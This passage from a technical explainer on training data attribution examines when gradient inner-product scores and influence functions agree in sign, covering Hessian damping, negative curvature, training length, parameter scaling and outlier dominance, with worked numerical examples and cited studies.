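The second factor can't be negative, so the sign depends only on the two prediction errors. The features affect only the size of the score, which is zero if they don't overlap.

If both examples have the same label, the errors are both negative for that class and both positive for every other class. All the products are therefore positive, and the training example counts as helpful. With only two classes, examples with different labels always count as harmful, so the sign depends only on whether the labels match.

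With more than two classes, an example with a different label can count as helpful if the model makes the same mistake on both. Suppose a model classifies digits as 4, 7 or 9. It gives a validation 7 the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and a training 4 the probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The errors are (0.1, −0.7, 0.6) and (−0.7, 0.1, 0.6), and their inner product is 0.22. Training on the 4 makes the model less inclined to answer 9, which also helps with the 7.

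The score for a validation set is an average over many images, so the features matter again, because their overlap affects how much each image contributes. This helps explain how the score can be used to find mislabelled data. If a 7 is labelled as a 1, its score is negative for the validation 7s and positive for the validation 1s. Its features overlap more with those of the 7s, so the average is negative if the model's errors on the two digits are similar. The score can therefore reveal this kind of harm, although it can never reveal that a correctly labelled 7 harms another 7.

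Including the inverse Hessian can change the sign of the input factor. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) approximates a layer's inverse Hessian with one matrix for the inputs and another for the errors. The input factor then becomes a_vᵀC⁻¹a, where C is the average outer product of each input with itself. This factor can be negative even when no feature is negative, as in the two-pixel example.

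Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, prove a related result for whole models with a single output, such as a price. An example's influence on a prediction is the example's training error multiplied by how strongly the prediction responds to a change in its label. To first order, deleting an example has the same effect as changing its label to what the model already predicts. In the taxi model, changing ride A's price from €1 to €2 moves θ to 2.1, while deleting the ride moves it to 2.11.

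The inverse Hessian appears only in the response. Leaving it out does not change the prediction errors, so for these models any disagreement in sign comes from the response. Geertsema and Geertsema also compared predicted responses with the results of refitting small networks on changed labels. On three datasets with 2,000 to a million training examples, the predictions explained at least 99% of the variation in the refitted results. In such models, the response that the inner product replaces therefore describes what retraining would do.

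### How much weight the flat directions deserve

These reversals depend on giving flat directions a large weight, and researchers disagree about whether to do so in large networks. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) points out that errors in the estimated Hessian matter most where the curvature is small. If the errors are equally large in every direction, the variance they cause in H⁻¹v grows as 1/h². In the two-direction example, this makes the variance 10,000 times larger in the flat direction than in the steep one.

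Their method therefore keeps only the steepest directions. Keeping one direction in the example gives an influence value of 0.1, which agrees in sign with the score but not with the full value of −2.4. With this method, they found mislabelled examples about as well as TracIn or better, and ten times faster. But this doesn't show that the signs match those of retraining.

Klochkov and Liu argue for the opposite treatment. They suggest that a language model's steep directions may represent general matters such as sentence structure, while the flat ones hold more specific content. To test this, they wrote ten facts in two ways each and compared the gradients of all 20 sentences in OPT. Compared with the plain cosine, including the damped inverse Hessian mostly lowered the similarity between unrelated sentences, and it made paraphrases easier to distinguish from them.

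Klochkov and Liu compare this to a search engine that gives less weight to words found in most documents. If they are right, the inner product tends to overstate how much unrelated texts help each other, and some positive signs will be wrong. Their experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it used only twenty sentences and involved no retraining. When the inverse can be computed accurately, as in Koh and Liang's logistic regression, keeping the flat directions seems right. In a large network, a sign that depends on a very flat direction may result from estimation error.

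### Negative curvature

The safe cases above assume that every curvature is positive. None of them holds if some hᵢ is negative, because dividing by it reverses the sign of the corresponding product. In a model with one parameter and negative curvature, the score and the influence value always have opposite signs. Even an example's influence on itself can come out as harmful.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that negative curvatures are common in networks, and Klochkov and Liu add that these curvatures aren't necessarily small.

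In a direction of negative curvature, the influence formula no longer describes what training does. The formula finds where the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero, but with negative curvature that point is a peak of the loss, and gradient descent moves away from it. The series of training steps in the previous section shows the difference. If the curvature stays fixed, T steps of size η give a product the weight

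[1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ]/h, where the superscript T is here the number of steps.

In a direction with curvature h = −0.1, 100 training steps with η = 0.1 give a weight of about +17, whereas the inverse Hessian gives −10. Training magnifies the example's effect in that direction without reversing it, so the inner product has the right sign here, unlike the influence value.

Light damping can make this worse. With a curvature of −0.1, raising the damping from 0.09 to 0.11 changes the weight from −100 to +100. A small change in damping, which people often choose by trial and error, can then reverse the sign of the influence value.

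Replacing the Hessian with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix avoids this, and the results for positive curvatures then apply to that matrix. For the last layer alone, the Hessian and the undamped Gauss–Newton matrix are equal because the outputs are linear in that layer's weights. Hong and colleagues explain that in networks with ReLU activations, the two matrices differ only in the entries for pairs of parameters in different layers.

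Still, discarding negative curvature may lose useful information. Hong and colleagues, working with small networks, inverted every curvature above 0.0001 in absolute value, including the negative ones, and used no damping. The full Hessian predicted the results of retraining at least about as well as the Gauss–Newton matrix, with the largest advantage early in training. This is evidence against the idea that negative curvature only does harm. But they measured rank correlation over random subsets of the data, and a method could score well on that while giving some examples the wrong sign.

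### Does heavy damping justify the inner product?

Yang and colleagues defend the inner product with the heavy-damping argument from the previous section. They add that the Hessian may have no usable inverse if the damping is too light. On this view, computing the inverse takes a lot of work and gives nearly the same answer.

In practice, though, damping is rarely that heavy. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for their network, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* tested values from 0.005 to 0.1. Even with Klochkov and Liu's damping of 5, the steepest direction in ResNet-18 gets only 1/55 of the weight of a flat one. Guaranteeing the sign at a cosine of 0.0075 would require damping about 66 times the largest curvature, or nearly 18,000 for ResNet-18.

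The argument holds for most directions, because a damping of 5 makes their weights almost equal. Klochkov and Liu's estimates of the average curvature imply that at most about 2,400 of OPT's 1.3 billion directions can have a curvature above 5. But gradients during training tend to align with the few steep directions, as Schioppa and colleagues note, so a large part of the inner product can come from directions that the damped inverse nearly removes.

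With enough damping, the gradient inner product has the same sign as the damped influence value, but that sign can still differ from the one ordinary retraining would give. In the two-direction example, a damping of 10 makes the training example count as helpful, but retraining without it would still lower the validation loss. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) notes that more damping makes the calculation more stable but biases it away from the true inverse.

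*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) tests this more directly by measuring how well influence values predict the results of retraining on random subsets at different levels of damping. As damping increased, the agreement often rose to a single peak and then fell. If the inner product were the best guide to retraining, the agreement would have kept improving with more damping. The peak supports Yang and colleagues' point that too little damping is harmful, but also suggests that a moderately damped Hessian contains information the inner product lacks. Because the test used correlations, it doesn't show how many signs change on either side of the peak.

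Yang and colleagues also found a near-perfect match between the score and the influence value in a logistic regression with two features. This match is encouraging for small, simple problems, but Koh and Liang's results on digits show that it doesn't hold for every logistic regression.

Some people prefer the inner product because its explanations make more sense to a viewer. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also starts from heavy damping and arrives at the cosine score, which it favours because influence functions often ranked unusual or mislabelled images highest, while the cosine score gave more coherent explanations. This is a good reason to use the score for finding similar images but a poor reason to trust its sign, because a search for similar images would miss examples like the training image of a 7 that harmed Koh and Liang's test image.

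## Early and incomplete training

People often compute inner-product scores before a model has finished training, either to choose data before a full run or because the developers stopped early. Yang and colleagues warn against relying on the scores in such cases. They write that when a model is far from convergence, its gradients can be noisy or unstable, and the validation gradient may not yet reflect the shape of the loss around the final model. The scores may then rank examples wrongly.

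Three different problems could explain this warning. The gradients may be too noisy to use. They may be accurate but describe only the next few steps, when the user wants to know about the finished model. Or the true effect of deleting an example may depend on how long training lasts, in which case no single score can be right for every length. Averaging over more data or more runs reduces the noise but does not solve the other two problems.

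Yang and colleagues' main evidence is that averaging scores over TracIn's checkpoints identified harmful images less well than scoring the final model alone. Any of the three problems could produce that result. Early gradients could also produce it, because they are usually larger than later ones and can dominate the average.

### Are early gradients noisier?

At a saved checkpoint with fixed data, both gradients are exact, apart from random elements such as dropout. The noise comes from the validation set being a limited sample, and it matters less when the examples' gradients point the same way, as they often do at the start of training. In the taxi model at θ = 0, the gradients of the four rides are −1, −3, −8 and −8, so a small increase in θ lowers the loss on every ride. At θ = 2 they are 1, −1, 0 and 0, which average to zero.

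As the model learns what the validation examples have in common, the part of the gradient they share shrinks, and the differences between them make up more of the validation gradient. A small validation set may therefore give a less reliable gradient direction late in training than early on.

Instability is the more convincing part of the warning. With steps of 0.2, the taxi model's scores change as follows:

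| Steps taken | θ | Validation gradient | Ride A | Ride B | Each long ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 18 | 48 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 | −1.25 | −1 |
| Fully trained | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

These changes come from the movement of θ, not from noise. The best θ for the validation ride is 1.5, so a ride that raises θ helps when θ is below 1.5 and hurts when it is above. Ride B's score is positive after one step and negative after three, and both signs are correct for a small step taken at that point in training.

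### How an example's effect builds up

To see how the effect of deletion depends on training length, take a quadratic training loss and compare two runs from the same starting point, one with the example and one without it. At each step, the run without the example misses its share of the gradient, g/n, which adds ηg/n to the gap between the two runs. As before, each step also multiplies the existing gap by 1 − ηh along an eigen-direction with curvature h, so

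new gap = (1 − ηh) × old gap + ηgᵢ/n.

After T steps the gap is gᵢ/n multiplied by

η[1 + (1 − ηh) + … + (1 − ηh)^(T−1)] = [1 − (1 − ηh)^T]/h.

This is the same weight used in the discussion of negative curvature. The effect on validation loss is the weighted sum of the products vᵢgᵢ, divided by n.

The derivation keeps g fixed and ignores the example's small contribution to the curvature. These approximations are accurate for a large dataset if both runs continue from a model already at its minimum, because the run that includes the example then stays there. In a run from scratch, g changes during training, so the formula is only a rough guide.

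When Tηh is much smaller than 1, the weight is close to ηT, whatever the curvature. If this holds in every direction, all the products get nearly the same weight, and the effect is about ηT/n times the inner-product score. As T grows, if ηh is between 0 and 2, (1 − ηh)^T approaches zero and the weight approaches 1/h, as in the influence value. This change happens at around 1/(ηh) steps, so it comes earlier in directions with higher curvature.

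The earlier two-direction example had curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and products of 1 and −0.25. With a step size of 0.05, the change comes after about 2 steps in the steep direction and about 200 in the flat one:

| Steps T | Weight, steep direction | Weight, flat direction | Effect of deletion × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | +0.038 |
| 3 | 0.088 | 0.149 | +0.050 |
| 8 | 0.0996 | 0.393 | +0.001 |
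| 9 | 0.0998 | 0.441 | −0.010 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 3.94 | −0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 9.93 | −2.38 |
| No limit | 0.1 | 10 | −2.4 |

The example helps through step 8 and harms after that, so its inner-product score of 0.75 has the wrong sign for any run longer than eight steps. If we halve the step size, the example helps through step 16, because the effect depends mostly on the product ηT.

In a real network, the highest-curvature directions leave the short-training regime almost at once. Klochkov and Liu estimated a largest curvature of 270 for ResNet-18. With a step size of 0.001, that direction leaves the regime after about four steps.

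Very flat directions may never reach the other limit. Yang and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-34, for 100 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 128, or about 39,100 steps. Their step size started at 0.1, so ηT was at most 3,910 if we ignore momentum. Directions with a curvature well below 1/3,910, or 0.00026, would still have nearly equal weights at the end. This is another reason, besides estimation error, not to give the flattest directions the full weight of 1/h. But ηT was far too large for the short-training argument to explain why their score worked on the finished network.

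### Unrolling a training run

Unrolled differentiation calculates this build-up for an actual run. It treats the run as one long formula that turns example weights into final parameters, and differentiates through every step. As *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes, it does not require the model to have converged. But the exact version has to store the parameters from every step. The largest model that Bae, Lin and colleagues knew to have been unrolled exactly had 300,000 parameters (*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, 2024).

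Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments. Within each segment it treats the average Hessian and the example's average gradient as constant, so a formula almost identical to the one above gives the effect that accumulates in that segment. It then multiplies that effect by exp(−ηKh) for each later segment of K steps, to account for what later training undoes. SOURCE normally used three segments and six checkpoints, so it takes about six times as much computation as influence values with the same Hessian approximation. They applied it to networks as large as GPT-2.

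Later training can reverse the sign of an example's influence just by undoing part of its effect. Suppose the two-direction example appears only in the first three steps, after which its effect is +0.050. Two more steps on other data with the same curvatures cut the steep part of the effect to a quarter and leave the flat part almost unchanged, so the total becomes −0.015. An example from an early stage of training can therefore turn from helpful to harmful even though the model never sees it again. To test such cases, Bae and colleagues trained image classifiers on one group of images and then on another, such as digits rotated by different angles. SOURCE predicted well how removing data from the first stage changed the final model.

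For a segment of K steps, the weight in the formula behaves much like 1/(h + λ), where the damping λ is 1/(ηK). A damped influence value is then a rough estimate for a run of limited length, and the length determines the damping, which people otherwise set by trial and error. In the two-direction example, this approximation puts the change of sign after step 6 instead of step 8. The relation between damping and run length also weakens the argument that heavy damping justifies using the inner product, since damping that heavy corresponds to a run of only a few steps.

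Bae and colleagues tested how training length affects which method works best. They retrained models on 100 random halves of the data and measured how well each method predicted the ranking of the results. When the original models were close to convergence, influence values generally did better than TracIn. The researchers then corrupted some of the targets or labels in Concrete, a dataset on concrete strength, and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and trained for only three passes. Here TracIn did better than influence values, and SOURCE did best.

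The training-length formula predicts that reversal. The reversal also shows that short training can degrade influence values more than it degrades a method without the Hessian, so Yang and colleagues' warning doesn't justify using influence values on under-trained models. But TracIn used a checkpoint from each of the three passes, so the test doesn't show that a single early score is reliable. The test also measured rankings, so it doesn't show how many signs were wrong.

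HYDRA, a 2021 method, leaves the Hessian out of unrolling, so later training never reduces an earlier step's effect. In a test on FashionMNIST, Bae and colleagues found that an accurate Hessian was important for good results.

### The limit of long training

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) prove in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the unrolled effect approaches the influence value as training continues, even for non-convex losses. Their theorem applies to stochastic gradient descent under several conditions.

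The step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum grows without bound, which corresponds to letting ηT go to infinity in the formula above. A schedule that lowers the step size to zero after a fixed number of steps has a finite sum, so training can stop before it converges along very flat directions.

The run must also settle at a local minimum, and quickly enough once it is close. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some directions, the calculated effect is likely to grow without limit. It also grows without limit if the example's gradient has a component along an exactly flat direction at the minimum, because the weight in the formula for T steps is ηT when the curvature is zero. The theorem therefore excludes this case. Nonzero curvatures must stay above some fixed positive value.

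Under these conditions, the effect on the parameters approaches H⁻¹g, computed without the exactly flat directions, plus a possible remainder along those directions that depends on the history of the run. The remainder is zero for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the theorem on the Concrete dataset. The correlation between the predictions of unrolling and influence values reached about 90% late in training, and was higher with smaller steps. The gradient of the measured output had almost no component in the flat directions, so the remainder hardly mattered. This test compares two estimates with each other on one small problem. In a separate test on the same data, they compared unrolling with real retraining after removing a fixed group of examples. Unrolling's predictions were closer to the retrained models' outputs than the original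 model's outputs were.

The theorem implies that long training does not make the weights equal, so the inner product, which leaves out the Hessian, does not become correct just because the model has converged.

### What a score of zero means

Calling a training example "helpful" or "harmful" based on a sign assumes that zero is the right dividing line. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, so their inner products with the validation gradient do too. The influence values also add up to zero, because the same H⁻¹ is applied to every example's gradient.

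The scores average zero, so unless all of them are zero, some must be negative, even in a dataset without errors. A negative score means only that an example is less aligned with the validation gradient than the average example. The share of negative scores need not be half. For example, ten mislabelled examples scoring −9 each would balance 90 correct ones scoring +1 each.

Deleting every example with a negative score is therefore a poor way to clean data, because the retrained model will have new negative scores. In the taxi model, deleting ride B and retraining gives ride A a score of 1.38 and each of the two long rides a score of −0.69. The long rides had scores of zero before the deletion, and their data is unchanged.

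When training includes a penalty on large parameters, the scores still add up to zero at the minimum if the penalty is counted as part of each example's loss, as Bae and colleagues (2022) do. If the scores leave out the penalty, they may not add up to zero.

Before training reaches the minimum, the average score is the inner product of the validation gradient and the average training gradient. To first order, a positive average means that another step on all the data would lower the validation loss. Early in training, the two gradients usually point in much the same direction, so the average is positive. If the part they share is large enough, nearly every example gets a positive score. For example, an untrained language model gives every word about the same probability, so almost any English text, even a bad one, can get a positive score by teaching the model that "the" is common.

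The opposite can happen once further training starts to raise the validation loss. After three steps in the taxi model, the average score is −0.625, and three of the four rides have negative scores.

Whether a positive early score correctly predicts the effect of deletion depends on what happens to the example's place in training. If the new run makes the same number of passes over the data, the example's gradient is simply missing. For a single step on the whole dataset, the effect is then about ηvᵀg/n, which has the same sign as the score. If the new run takes the same number of steps with full batches, other examples fill the gap. Writing ḡ for the average training gradient, the effect becomes

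η(vᵀg − vᵀḡ)/(n − 1),

which depends on the example's score minus the average score.

In the first step of the taxi model, ride A scores 6, but the average score is 30. If we delete ride A and average over the other three rides, the step takes θ to 1.27 instead of 1, and the validation loss falls to 0.11 instead of 0.50. Ride A made the first step less useful, despite its positive score. Someone choosing data for a fixed number of training steps should therefore compare early scores with their average, not with zero. At the minimum of the training loss, the average is zero, so the two comparisons agree.

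### An example that helps early and harms later

In the two-direction example, the products vᵢgᵢ stayed fixed and only their weights changed. In a neural network, the products can change too, as the model moves from broad distinctions to finer ones. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*.

Lee and colleagues measured influence by sampling many slightly different sets of parameters around a checkpoint and checking whether the losses on two examples rose and fell together. When the losses move together, giving one example more weight lowers the loss on the other. This measure, the Bayesian influence function, needs no inverse Hessian and works at any point in training. For large datasets and well-behaved models, it approaches the influence value. Lee and colleagues give helpful examples negative values, so the signs below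 are the reverse of theirs.

One theory describes learning as a series of transitions between phases, each with its own pattern of influence. Each transition adds an effect that depends on how much the loss on each of the two examples changes from the old phase to the new one. The effect is helpful if both losses fall and harmful if one falls while the other rises. It is strongest halfway through the transition. The theory therefore predicts that influence will change sign and peak sharply.

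The test used a small network trained on eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network received only the identity of each object and had to produce a list of 15 features. It had two linear layers with 50 hidden units, and it trained for 10,000 passes from very small starting weights. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in the data first, so it separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats.

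While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn the sparrow's features and harmed its learning of the pine's. When the network began separating mammals from birds, the dog example started to harm its learning of the sparrow's features too. This harm peaked when the two groups separated in the network's hidden layer. The dog's influence on the cat at first resembled its influence on birds, but later diverged from it.

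The structure of this network implies a similar change of sign, although Lee and colleagues did not compute inner-product scores. Each object has its own weights in the first layer, so the dog and the sparrow share only the second layer's weights. As in any linear layer, the score is the inner product of their prediction errors multiplied by the inner product of their hidden activations.

Early in training, the network fails to predict features that the dog and the sparrow share, so their errors overlap and the score is positive. Once it has learned those features, it predicts a blend of mammal and bird features for every animal. This gives the dog too many bird features and the sparrow too few, so their errors point in opposite directions. The score turns negative because their hidden activations still overlap, since both are animals. When the network fits both, the errors disappear and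 the score goes to zero, and a score from the end of training would show neither of the earlier stages.

In the most important check, Lee and colleagues removed the dog, retrained the network and compared the losses on the other objects throughout the run. The changes followed the same pattern as the Bayesian measure and a separate mathematical derivation, which gave the dog slightly less weight instead of removing it. Agreement with the Bayesian measure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lee and colleagues displayed the settings that correlated best with retraining. But the retraining results show that the true effect of leaving out an example can change sign with the length of training, so an early score here can be correct at the time and wrong for a longer run.

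When the dog was removed for only 100 passes at a time, removing it around pass 3,000 did the most harm to learning the cat, and removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier. The same example can therefore be worth including at one stage of training and leaving out at another.

Lee and colleagues then looked for such changes in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. In a 14-million-parameter model, they measured the influence between tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model predicts. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets and similar marks improved the model's predictions of closing ones, and vice versa. The effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. The early agreement is consistent with a shared gradient direction but does not test for one directly.

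A finer breakdown showed that opening and closing brackets of the same type could help each other again later in training. This happened for curly, square and angle brackets but not for parentheses. An average over a broad class of data can therefore hide examples with the opposite sign.

Lee and colleagues found that influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern began to rise after about 128 training steps and peaked at around 30,000. For example, if "Harry Potter" appears in a text, the model can later predict "Potter" after "Harry". They also trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps. On random sequences that repeated halfway through, influence between the repeated parts rose sharply just after the parts of the network that copy patterns began to form. Giving repeated patterns more weight at that point sped up the formation of these network parts much more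 than doing so earlier.

That experiment supports the claim about timing. The sign changes in language models were not tested by retraining in the same way, so the evidence for them is weaker than for those in the small network.

Sign changes also affect methods that add up scores over a training run. Lee and colleagues point out that an example's early help and later harm may cancel, which hides its effect at each stage. The total is still the right quantity for deciding whether to delete the example from the whole run, provided that the method accounts for what later training undoes. The separate stages matter more when the decision is when to show the example to the model.

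### Separating deletion from further training

Early stopping also makes it harder to define a correct score. If someone deletes an example and continues training, the measured effect can include changes that the extra training would have caused anyway.

For example, suppose we stop the taxi model after three steps, at θ = 1.75, where the validation loss is 0.125. If we then delete ride B and train to convergence, θ rises to 1.89 and the loss to 0.30, which makes ride B look helpful. But training to convergence with ride B still in the data would have raised the loss to 0.50, so the ride harms the fully trained model.

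Bae and colleagues (2022) call this mismatch the non-convergence gap, one of five parts into which they divide the difference between influence values and retraining. Two others come from damping and from starting the new run at the trained parameters instead of from scratch. The last two are calculation errors from the linear approximation and from computing H⁻¹v only approximately. Bae and colleagues measured each part by how much it changed the network's outputs on the training data.

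In logistic regression, all five parts were small. In neural networks, the non-convergence gap and the parts due to the starting point and damping were much larger than the calculation errors. The non-convergence gap shrank as the researchers trained a digit classifier for longer. It was the largest of the five parts in a two-layer Transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind current language models. They trained this model for only ten passes over the data because it began to overfit after a few. Language-model developers also tend to stop before convergence, so this gap may matter in practice, although one small model is weak evidence about large ones.

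The proximal Bregman response function, which influence values closely matched in Bae and colleagues' tests, removes the effect of further training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that the function's penalties on changed predictions and changed parameters are never negative and are both zero at the stopped model. That model is therefore already at a minimum, and only the deletion can change its parameters.

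With squared error, replacing the training loss with the penalty on changed predictions amounts to replacing the training labels with the model's own predictions. In the stopped taxi model, every short ride would cost €1.75 and every long ride €3.50. If we then remove the pull of ride B's real price and use no damping, θ falls to 1.61 and the validation loss falls to 0.025. Ride B is therefore harmful by this standard, which agrees with its score of −1.25.

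Bae and colleagues argue that this makes influence values more useful than retraining for understanding a single example, since further training is only a nuisance. Their argument is reasonable when the comparison adds training to the stopped model, but a developer who deletes an example will often repeat the run from the start and stop at the same point. If we repeat the three steps without ride B and average over the other rides, θ reaches 1.77 and the validation loss is 0.144, slightly higher than before. Ride B is slightly helpful in this comparison, so both its score and its influence value have the wrong sign for predicting what happens when the run is repeated without it.

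Continued training can also move a network away from the minimum that the influence value describes. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) tracked the test loss while retraining two networks after a deletion. The loss stayed steady for a tiny network trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, but jumped sharply for a network with 128 hidden units trained on handwritten digits. They interpret the jump as the model leaving its earlier minimum. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.85 in absolute value for both networks, even though the predictions for the digit network were far from the actual changes.

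## Lost magnitudes and scores too close to zero

In Epifano and colleagues' digit network, influence values put deletions in roughly the right order even though their sizes were far off. The size of an inner-product score doesn't even correspond to a change in loss, because the score leaves out the Hessian. The sign of a small score can also depend on things unrelated to the training example, such as the scale of the parameters or which validation examples were available.

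### Units and scale

In the taxi model, θ is in euros per kilometre and the loss is in squared euros. A gradient is a change in loss per unit of θ, so its unit is the euro-kilometre, and the score's unit is the square of that. Dividing the score by the curvature, which is in squared kilometres, gives squared euros, the unit of the loss. Ride A's influence value of 0.8, divided by the number of rides (four), therefore predicts a rise of 0.2 in validation loss, but its score of 2 doesn't predict any particular change.

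If we measure distance in metres instead, every gradient becomes 1,000 times larger and ride A's score rises to 2,000,000. The curvature also becomes a million times larger, so the influence value stays at 0.8.

In TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues multiply the gradient inner product by the step size. The result is in units of loss, but it still doesn't estimate the effect of deleting a training example.

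With several parameters, the choice of scale can also change the score's sign. In the two-direction example, the curvatures were 10 and 0.1, the gradients were (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the score was 0.75. If we measure the second parameter in units ten times larger, the gradients become (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the score becomes −24. The second curvature rises to 10, so the influence value is still −2.4. Because the two curvatures are now equal, the score has the right sign.

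Neural networks offer many such choices of scale. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) uses the example of attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each word draws on the others. Each head multiplies its query weights by its key weights. Doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves every prediction unchanged, but it halves the query gradients and doubles the key gradients.

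Kim tested how this affects the choice of attention heads, not the scores of training examples. In 66 comparisons on text classifiers, two versions of the same model typically shared only one of the three heads with the largest gradients. But the same rule applies to inner-product scores. Suppose the query weights contribute 3 to an example's score and the key weights contribute −1. After the rescaling, they contribute 0.75 and −4, so the example's score changes from helpful to harmful even though the model makes the same predictions.

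Kim chose the rescalings deliberately, whereas balancing the weights in eight public models required scaling factors of only 0.837 to 1.077, which would change each contribution by at most about 43%. Ordinary imbalance is therefore mainly a problem for scores whose positive and negative parts nearly cancel. Influence values avoid the problem only without damping, because damping adds the same constant to every curvature, and the effect of that constant also depends on the choice of scale.

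### Flat directions and the order of examples

The score omits what the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls a Hessian-based distortion of the inner product, so it undervalues gradients in flat directions. *GEX* (Kim, Kim and Yang, 2023) gives an example's influence on itself as the sum of gᵢ²/hᵢ over all directions, where gᵢ is the gradient's component in direction i and hᵢ is the curvature there. If two examples have gradients of length 1, one in a direction with curvature 10 and the other in a direction with curvature 0.1, their self-influences are 0.1 and 10, but the inner product of each gradient with itself is 1.

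Exactly flat directions are an exception. *GEX* proves that if a network has more parameters than training outputs and fits them all with zero squared error, many directions have no curvature, and the training gradients have no component along them. The largest influence values therefore come from directions that are nearly flat.

Scores can have the right sign for two examples and still rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the validation gradient is again (1, 0.5), with curvatures of 10 and 0.1. A steep example with gradient (2, 0) has a score of 2 and an influence value of 0.2. A flat example with gradient (0, 0.4) has a score of 0.2 and an influence value of 2. Both are helpful, but the score ranks the steep example far ahead even though it has only a tenth of the flat one's influence.

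No single conversion factor would fix this, since one score is ten times too large and the other ten times too small. But if all the products vᵢgᵢ are positive for both examples, the order can be wrong only when the larger score is less than k times the smaller one, where k is the condition number.

### Why outliers get extreme scores

For a fixed validation gradient, a training example's rank depends on the length of its gradient multiplied by that gradient's cosine with the validation gradient. The length can easily outweigh the cosine. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. Suppose this probability is 0.01 for a well-fitted example and 0.9 for an outlier whose feature vector has the same length. The outlier's gradient is 90 times as long, so the outlier ranks higher even if its cosine is 0.01 and the well-fitted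 example's is 0.8.

How much gradients shrink depends on the loss. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cars from trucks and tracked small groups of images, including 50 with the wrong label. With cross-entropy loss, gradients vanished as the network became confident about an image, but persisted for the mislabelled images. With squared error, gradients persisted even for confidently classified images, because they depend on how far the output still is from its target. Outliers are therefore likely to dominate the scores more under cross-entropy.

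Including the inverse Hessian does not solve this problem. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (*RelatIF*, 2020) found the five training images with the largest positive influence on each of 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The 10,000 lists of five could have included 50,000 different images but contained only 4,869. On average, the model gave these images' labels a probability of just 0.51.

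Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Barshan and colleagues wanted to explain predictions to users, who learn little from seeing the same odd images repeatedly, but they accept that someone debugging a model may want those images. Outliers can also have large real effects. When they removed the most influential example for each of 100 test digits and retrained a logistic regression model, its parameters and training losses changed about ten times as much as when they removed more typical examples.

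### Dividing by length

The cosine score removes both gradient lengths. Barshan and colleagues' alternative, relative influence, divides the influence value by a measure of how much the example affects the model as a whole. It has two versions:

limit on parameters: vᵀH⁻¹g / ‖H⁻¹g‖

limit on losses: vᵀH⁻¹g / √(gᵀH⁻¹g)

The first identifies the example whose reweighting would change the test loss most for a given small movement of the parameters. The second does the same for a given expected squared change in the model's losses. If all curvatures are positive, the divisors are too, so relative influence has the same sign as the influence value. The cosine score has the same sign as the inner product, so it keeps any sign error caused by leaving out the Hessian.

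The measures can also disagree about order, as the steep and flat examples show:

| Measure | Steep example | Flat example |
|---|---|---|
| Inner-product score | 2 | 0.2 |
| Influence value | 0.2 | 2 |
| Cosine score | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Relative influence, limit on parameters | 1 | 0.5 |
| Relative influence, limit on losses | 0.32 | 1.58 |

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared such measures on image, text and tabular data, checking how often the top-ranked training example belonged to the class that the model predicted for the test example. It did so 99.6% of the time with the cosine score, 77.9% with relative influence with the limit on losses, 70.1% with the inner product and 37.2% with the influence value. The measures that didn't adjust for gradient length kept ranking the same few training examples with very long gradients highest,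 whatever their class.

This is good evidence for using the cosine to find similar examples. It is weak evidence about harm, because the test counts any example from the same class as a success, even one like the 7s that harmed Koh and Liang's test image.

Dividing by length also seems to do little to improve predictions of retraining results. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced an attribution method of the same name, tested a cosine version of TracIn. The cosine version's performance was generally indistinguishable from ordinary TracIn's.

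When a training example is scored against a whole validation set, dividing by the length of the average validation gradient keeps the sign of the score, but dividing each validation gradient by its own length before averaging can change it. Suppose a training gradient has length 1, and two validation gradients have lengths 10 and 1. If their cosines with the training gradient are −0.3 and 0.9, the inner products are −3 and 0.9, which average −1.05, but the cosines average +0.3.

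To first order, −1.05 describes the effect of a small training step on the average validation loss. The average cosine gives both validation examples equal weight, however strongly their losses respond. Equal weighting can be sensible if one odd validation example dominates, but a positive average cosine doesn't mean that the average loss will fall.

### Large contributions that cancel

Long gradients can also come from parameters that nearly every example uses. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) describes a "cancellation effect", in which individual examples get large scores that mostly cancel when added up.

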